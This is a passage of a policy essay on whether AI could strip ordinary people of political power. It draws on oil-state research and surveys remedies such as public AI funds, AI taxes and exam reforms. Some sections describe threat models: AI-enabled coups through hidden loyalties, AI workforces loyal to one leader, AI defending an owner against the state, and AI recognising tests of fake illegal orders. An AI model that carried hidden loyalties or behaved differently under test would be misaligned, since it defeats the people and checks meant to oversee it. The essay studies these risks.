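Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that it does. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year, and five times as often as those that produced at least $500.

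Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until about 1970, a few international companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and rulers could use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. If the comparison with AI holds, the danger to democracy begins when the state depends on AI profits for its income, as it would if it taxed AI heavily to support people without work.

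The evidence is more encouraging on whether a windfall would destroy a democracy that already exists. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted average of countries that had been similar beforehand but had not had the same oil shock. On average, democracy scores were about 8% lower than the comparison predicted. For example, if the comparison is 60% one country with a score of 0.7 and 40% another with a score of 0.5, the expected score is 0.62, and an 8% shortfall would mean an actual score of about 0.57. But India and Colombia, which were already very democratic, showed no significant change.

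Drago and Laine cite this study as showing what happened after countries discovered oil, but its main analysis starts from the year when discoveries peaked. The theory is that rulers try harder to keep power once they expect to find less new oil. This matters for the comparison between oil and AI, because Drago and Laine think AI will never run out.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* tracked 36 countries before and after their year of highest oil production. Their democracy scores were flat for the ten years before the peak and rose during the 20 years after it. This is what we would expect if a government that loses oil revenue and needs its citizens' taxes again has to give them more say.

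*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled earlier results and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, but that the link varies a lot between regions. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, argues that any harm oil does to democracy is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

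Oil seems to have preserved autocracy more than it created it, even in the OPEC countries, where the resource curse looks strongest. *Oil countries what kind of capitalism?* (Paldam and Saadaoui, 2025) found that wealth mostly consolidated the authoritarian rule that 18 of these countries already had. The comparison with oil therefore gives people in established democracies only modest reason to fear losing political power, and gives people in autocracies more. But every oil state has needed people to staff its army and ministries, so this research cannot show what would happen to a democracy that did not need people for anything.

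### Deliberate seizure of power

The gradual account doesn't require anyone to be trying to take power, but the same technology could help someone who wanted to take it quickly. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, warns that leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials could seize control, even in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as military strategy and hacking.

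*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently rely on other people to keep them in power. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government in Moscow but failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader with AI soldiers and officials might not face that problem.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with decisive abilities. Forethought has no past cases to learn from, so it cannot estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. It suggests that automating an army or a civil service is dangerous even when the government doing it has good intentions, because a later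 government would inherit a workforce that may never refuse orders.

### Who controls AI now

Very few organisations can afford to build the most capable AI. The largest data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, which is roughly the average electricity use of 750,000 American homes. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Almost no newcomer can spend on this scale, but the spending also makes Anthropic dependent on investors, suppliers and customers, who can refuse to fund it, supply it or buy from it.

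The companies also decide who may use their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public may wait longer for future models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

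Withholding a dangerous AI model is meant to keep people safe, but it would give a small group sole access to the most capable AI, which is the outcome Forethought warns about. Releasing the model would spread power more widely, including to criminals.

Somewhat weaker AI is widely available. More than a billion people use chatbots, and anyone can download Chinese models that are some months behind the best public ones. No company can withdraw a model that people have already copied, but a copy is of limited use without chips to run it on. Someone running a single agent at home would need about 100 years to match the work that OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Using AI also gives people little control over it, because customers have no vote on what the next model will do or who will get it.

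### Votes, pensions and the force of law

Those who reject the claim that people lose political power when they are no longer needed economically usually start with the fact that rights do not depend on being useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

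But they could keep that power on paper while losing it in practice. No bill becomes law in Britain without the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar future in which humans keep formal authority but have no real influence. Voters might choose between parties whose policies all come from the same few AI systems, and ministers might approve recommendations they cannot judge. Voting rights would slow the loss of influence, because somebody would have to work around them, but they might not prevent it.

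Pensioners are a better counterexample, since most do no paid work yet have a great deal of political power. In nearly every year since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, a promise they have not made to people of working age. Children cannot vote, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. States also protect people with severe disabilities who may never hold a job. These cases refute the simple version of the claim, that a government abandons each person as soon as she stops producing.

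The example of pensioners does not refute the claim that a whole population would lose political power if it were not needed economically. Pensioners have children who work, and workers expect to grow old. The officials who pay their pensions and the police who would face them at a protest are also people, often with elderly parents of their own. If nearly everyone were economically unnecessary, there would be no productive majority to stand up for the rest.

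The belief that people have rights whether or not they are useful would remain. Drago and Laine list such moral changes among the reasons that states began to care more about people, so even in their account incentives are not the only cause. Beliefs can outlast the conditions that produced them, sometimes for centuries. The objection has force as long as judges, soldiers and civil servants are human and hold these beliefs. Once AI does their jobs, the objection works only if the AI respects the same rights and refuses to help anyone who violates them.

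### Competition and early action

Competition between companies and countries makes it harder for any one group to take over, because anyone planning a coup with the best AI would face rivals whose AI is nearly as good. Public frontier models have only a short lead over open ones, which also makes a takeover harder. This is a strong objection to the worry that a group will deliberately seize power, though it gets weaker if companies keep their best models to themselves.

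Competition between AI owners may make gradual disempowerment worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments replace people because of competition. A country that kept human officers in charge of every military decision might lose to one that did not. Competing owners also have no particular reason to share power with everyone else.

Whether competition helps ordinary people depends on what it rewards. Drago and Laine compare bronze and iron weapons. Bronze weapons worked well, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield and power became centralised. Iron later let states arm a large part of the population, and power spread out again. Competition was fierce in both periods. AI would resemble iron if it makes each person more productive, and bronze if it works without people and needs huge data centres.

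People can also act while they still have leverage. At the end of 2026, most governments still depend on workers for taxes and on human soldiers for security, and voters can still remove most elected leaders. Norway had strong institutions before its oil money arrived, but Guyana's democracy was fragile when its more recent oil boom began. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, concludes that Guyana's democracy has proved resilient because politicians reformed the rules of political competition, rather than because they built institutions to keep oil wealth out of politics.

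This objection rebuts the claim that people must lose power, since nothing in the argument prevents them from acting first, but not the claim that they will lose it if they do nothing. It also gets weaker over time, because each job or office that people hand to AI reduces their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues agree that intervention is still possible but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

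### Whether the owners would stay in control

The argument about an elite assumes that whoever owns the AI will keep the power it brings. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which Drago and Laine later reworked for their series, makes the case that money will buy results more easily than ever once it can pay for machine labour. People who start out rich would then have a permanent advantage. (A note added to the essay says that "capital" includes factories and data centres, and that its main concern is humanity's position rather than inequality between people.)

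The AI policy researcher Séb Krier and others criticise the assumption that owning capital decides who holds power. There is some historical support for their criticism. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the entrepreneurs were people with abilities the aristocrats lacked, and under full automation no human newcomer would have that advantage.

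Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026) that the owners would lose control anyway. He assumes that AI can do all work more cheaply than people. Shareholders would then contribute nothing, and their wealth would consist of legal claims that the state chooses to enforce. In a serious war, the state would want their factories. Seizing property today discourages people from working and investing, because they fear losing the proceeds, but AI systems would keep working under a new owner.

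In Borretti's account, the human leaders of the state would lose power next. They need sleep, know a fraction of what their AI knows, and slow down every decision. A state that let AI decide would defeat one that waited for human decisions, so the surviving states would eventually have humans in charge only in name.

Borretti calls his claim that "the rich just don't have that much political power" the crux of the disagreement, and many readers will reject it. Wealthy people fund campaigns and lobby governments, and could use that influence to prevent a seizure long before any war. He also concedes that an economy of people and AI working together might be more productive than one run by AI alone, in which case people would still be needed. His second step depends on conflict between states being so severe that any country would suffer for keeping humans in charge.

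Theodore Kaczynski treated rule by an elite and rule by machines as separate futures, whereas Borretti expects the first to lead to the second. Ordinary people lose power in both accounts, but if Borretti is right, the elite would eventually lose it to machines too.

Even the first step, seizing the owners' property, requires AI that obeys the state. If the AI in the factories and data centres obeyed the company's founder instead, it might defend him against the soldiers sent to take possession. Legal ownership would then matter much less than whose orders the AI had been trained to follow.

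## What could prevent these outcomes

Few of the proposed remedies address more than one of the six claims, and some would worsen a problem described in another. The remedies for lost ability are the cheapest, and schools and employers could start most of them without a new law.

### Exams and study modes

Schools can give students a reason to learn to work unaided by testing them unaided. England already does this with calculators, which pupils may use in two of their three GCSE maths papers but not in the third. Exam boards could split other subjects into one paper that allows AI and one that does not. Supervised exams cost more to run than coursework and are a poor test of long projects such as dissertations. But students who know they will have to write an essay without AI in the exam have less reason to let a chatbot write their essays during the year. To find out whether the change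 worked, exam boards would compare marks on the unaided paper with those of earlier years.

Chatbot companies have added guided help to their products, such as Gemini's Guided Learning, which the pupils in Sierra Leone used. ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and asks questions before it shows an answer, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025). In a randomised test by OpenAI, students with access to Study Mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students without AI. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and this comparison doesn't show whether students learn more with Study Mode than with ordinary ChatGPT.

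Students can turn Study Mode off, as The Decoder points out, and many seem to dislike guidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) examined 500 conversations between students and AI. When the AI offered guidance, 49.0% ignored it, 20.8% reworded their questions to get around it, and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. More guidance may not help much. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) found that, in real use, the amount of guidance a chatbot gave was only weakly related to how much students engaged with it. Promoting an AI tool may not help either. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) found that students at a university in Chile whom a researcher encouraged to use an AI course assistant reported using it more but did no better on their midterm.

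These students are responding to ordinary incentives. A student with an essay due at midnight gets a mark for the essay whether or not she learns from writing it. A company that forced users into a study mode would lose many of them to a rival that gave quick answers. In Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*, the instructional-design expert Nina Patel warns that students under deadline pressure may opt out of the mode unless it is locked on. A school can do this for school accounts but not on a student's own phone, so study modes will probably work best where students also face an exam without AI.

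### Practice at work

Employers also have a reason to prefer quick answers. Suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast, and a firm has them work without it for two hours of a 40-hour week. The firm loses 2.5% of its output immediately. It benefits only when the AI fails or makes a mistake that a skilled person catches, and by then the programmer may work for a competitor. A regulator, professional body or insurer could solve this by requiring every firm to do the same.

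Aviation has the most experience with scheduled practice. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand regularly, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It also recommends testing pilots with unexpected problems, because they know the standard exercises too well to show their true skill in them. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Airlines do not have to follow this advice, but separate rules require pilots to train in certain manoeuvres by hand.

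Such advice is of limited use if nobody checks whether it works. The FAA had already urged airlines in January 2013 to promote manual flying, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand, or whether airlines had given them more chances to do so. The audit cites a 2010 study in which pilots averaged 3.2 out of 5 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standards. But the auditors credit better automation with contributing to America's impressive safety record, so weaker manual skills do not necessarily mean more accidents overall.

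### How a hospital could set its own rules

Suppose a hospital has ten doctors who each do 400 colonoscopies a year, using AI that marks possible growths. The hospital first decides which skills its doctors need to practise. They already steer the camera themselves, so that skill needs no extra practice. They can let AI draft their reports as long as they check the drafts. But they must still be able to spot growths by eye, for days when the AI is down and to catch what it misses.

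The hospital therefore turns the AI off one day in five, so that each doctor does 80 examinations a year without it. Before the hospital introduced the AI, every doctor found adenomas in about 30% of patients. The hospital might want to retrain any doctor whose unaided rate falls below 25%. But a doctor whose skill has not changed has about a one-in-seven chance of falling below 25% by luck in only 80 examinations, so the hospital would needlessly retrain one or two of its ten doctors in a typical year. Luck would hardly ever bring the rate across all 800 unaided examinations below 25%, so 25% is a sensible warning threshold for the whole department.

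The hospital can test each doctor every six months by having her look for growths in short recorded clips, 100 that contain one mixed with others that don't. If she usually finds 90, she has only about a 2% chance of finding fewer than 84 by luck. If she scores below 84, the hospital could remind her to search the whole bowel wall and then test her again. If her score recovers, she had probably just got used to waiting for the AI's markings; otherwise, she needs retraining. The clips can't show how carefully she searches when examining a real patient, so the hospital still needs the department's detection rate.

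Practice days could harm some patients. If AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, as it did on average in the 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors would miss adenomas in about 64 patients a year that they would have found with AI. The hospital could avoid much of this harm by hiding the AI's markings while the doctor searches each part of the bowel, then showing them before she moves on. But doctors might search less carefully if they knew the markings were coming. If scores hold steady for two years, the hospital could try making one day in ten a practice day and see whether scores stay up.

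For creative work and shared knowledge, more varied chatbots and better public forums would be easier to put into practice than a limit on AI's accuracy.

### What a basic income would cost

If AI reduces what people can earn, governments could pay everyone a universal basic income, which is a regular sum with no conditions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that trials have generally found improvements in people's well-being and financial security, with little reduction in how much they work. But no country has adopted a basic income permanently, and trials provide little evidence about the effects of the taxes that would pay for one.

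Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now spends.

Growiec and colleagues call a basic income by itself neutral for inequality because an equal payment leaves the dollar gap between two incomes unchanged, but the payment does lower the ratio between them. If one person has $10,000 a year, another has $100,000, and each receives $10,000 more, the gap is still $90,000, but the richer person has 5.5 times as much as the poorer one instead of ten times. The taxes that fund the payment could reduce inequality further or increase it again.

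A fixed basic income would also matter less and less in a fast-growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues suggest tying it to income from capital. They expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases, so the payment would need continuing political support.

### Public shares in AI companies

The public could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing their profits every year. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest such proposal. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest American AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a public fund. According to Fortune (2026), the bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales.

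Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. OpenAI has discussed a much smaller plan, to give the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Earlier in the year, Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. These are the payments that each plan could fund for 340 million people:

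| Plan | Value of the shares | Yearly payout | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, paying out 5% | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| Sanders's fund, paying out 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Sanders's fund, paying out 3% | $7 trillion | $210 billion | $620 |
| Sanders's fund if share prices halve, paying out 5% | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |

The 5% payout may be too optimistic. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November, so a 5% dividend to all its shareholders would cost $75 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but the public would then own less of the companies. Even at 5%, a fund would need about $82 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 a month, nearly half of everything American households own.

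If the companies lost value, a fund that owned half of each would bear half of the loss, and people's payments could shrink. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose any purchase money.

Alaska runs a similar scheme with oil money. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's fund holds $91 billion and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The payment peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. The fund also helps pay for the state's budget, so dividends compete with other public spending.

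People could also hold the shares individually. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital and think it has two advantages over a basic income: it spreads ownership as well as income, and payments grow automatically with profits. They argue that people should not be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers that they were allowed to sell. Many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers acquired large stakes.

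The United States has begun a small program to widen share ownership. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a stock market account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5% a year, each child will have about $2,400 at 18. That would be useful, but not enough to replace a wage.

Other proposals from 2026 are less detailed. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), and the British MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, August 2026). Scott Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that none of the American proposals explains how a citizen would earn a stake, hold it or receive money from it. This is slightly unfair to Sanders, whose office describes direct payments.

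*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. But the Hoover Institution considers it uncertain whether such a transfer is legally or politically possible in the United States. Milanović estimates that almost 60% of households have practically no cash income from capital. If a fund did go ahead, a fall in that share would be one sign of success.

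### What to tax

Governments that prefer taxes to shares have to decide what to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is harder to tax than a physical machine, because it is intangible, easy to move and part of many other services. One option is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Growiec and colleagues think this could reduce inequality at first but would become the least effective option as AI got cheaper. For example, a 10% tax on an hour of AI translation that costs $2 brings in 20 cents. If the price fell to 2 cents, people would have to buy 100 times as much translation for the tax to raise the same amount.

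In one model, Strong AI makes software abundant, while the chips and robots it needs remain scarce and earn nearly all the income. A tax on chips, robots or capital in general would therefore continue to raise revenue. But companies can move these abroad, along with their profits, so countries would have to coordinate their taxes. Land can't be moved, but land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so a tax on them could not replace most wages.

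Growiec and colleagues describe two ways to make avoidance harder. A government could base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that moving its headquarters would not lower the contribution. Or governments could cap how many chips and robots companies may build, sell permits for them and share the proceeds with citizens. Evasion would be harder because companies would pay before they built anything, but the cap would require an international agreement and close monitoring.

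A tax on consumption would be easier to introduce and would discourage investment less. However, it falls more heavily on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income. It would also not cover anything that AI systems produced for their own use.

### Spreading control of AI

Money alone would not prevent a small group from controlling AI. Competition authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive deals and split companies up. Sanders's bill would make large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, mainly so that the public fund could own half of the AI part. Competition cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025, by which time AI had gone from writing unreliable paragraphs to writing software.

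Governments can also provide computing power to universities, small companies and public services that can't afford their own. Several do, but on a far smaller scale than the leading companies. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Britain in 2025, uses about 5 megawatts, while the computing equipment at Colossus 2 uses about 190 times as much. Public computing can support research and independent checks on companies' models, but at this size it can't match what the companies build. Governments could measure its success by how many capable groups can test or improve advanced AI without a leading company's permission.

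Open models, which anyone can download, reduce dependence on AI companies. They cost the public little, but someone has to pay for training them, and companies can stop publishing them. Governments could fund open models themselves, perhaps using publicly owned computers.

Disclosure rules would at least let outsiders see who has the most capable AI and what they use it for. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a company might avoid it by using a model only internally. A rule meant to prevent secret concentrations of power would have to cover internal models too.

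To make a coup harder, governments could require that military and police AI refuse illegal orders, and have independent experts check it for hidden loyalties. They could buy systems from several suppliers so that no single company's AI controlled all of them. They could also keep people in enough key positions to stop an illegal operation, though this would sacrifice some speed and efficiency. It would be hard to show that the safeguards worked, because a hidden loyalty might not be detectable until somebody used it. Regular tests with fake illegal orders would provide some evidence, though an AI system might recognise a test.

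### When remedies conflict

Open models spread power to criminals as well as to everyone else. A company could delay publishing each model to give others time to fix the security flaws the model can exploit, but during the delay only the company would have the model.

Basic income and public funds protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on a government that can stop the payments. Shares owned by individuals might be safer, since taking them would break property law, but they are worth little if courts no longer enforce that law. Taxes on AI can also make a government depend on AI companies for revenue, as some governments depend on oil.

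A government that owns AI shares also has a reason not to regulate AI. If a new safety rule lowered share prices by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may offer stakes partly as insurance against regulation. Sanders, by contrast, wants to use public ownership to restrain the companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* highlights how much power the commission would have. A president who chose loyal members could gain influence over every large AI company in the country, so this remedy for concentrated wealth could further concentrate political power. A fund without voting rights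 would avoid this risk, but it would give the public no say in what the companies do.

### The view that people and markets will adapt

Some people think AI needs no special policies. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues against an AI wealth fund, saying that new technology does not always require new policy ideas and that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. A more general argument is that people will learn new skills and find new jobs, as they did after earlier inventions, while existing taxes and welfare support those who need help.

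Growiec and colleagues' model partly supports this view. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Suppose an operation costs $10,000, half for planning and half for the surgeon. If AI cuts the cost of planning to $50, nearly all of the remaining price goes to the surgeon. In this case, inequality in the model rises at first but eventually falls back towards its earlier level without any new policy. But if AI can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to capital approaches 100%. The optimistic view therefore depends on AI being unable to do some essential work, and on people being able to wait for wages to recover.

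People may also protect their own abilities, as professional Go players did, and employers could pay more for people who can catch AI's mistakes. But markets can reward unaided ability only if somebody measures it. Go tournaments do this, while most employers have no equivalent and may discover a loss of ability only when the software is gone, as the accountants' managers did.

The market is less likely to protect people's political power. A company can profit by selling people useful AI, but it has no similar reason to make sure they can still influence their government.
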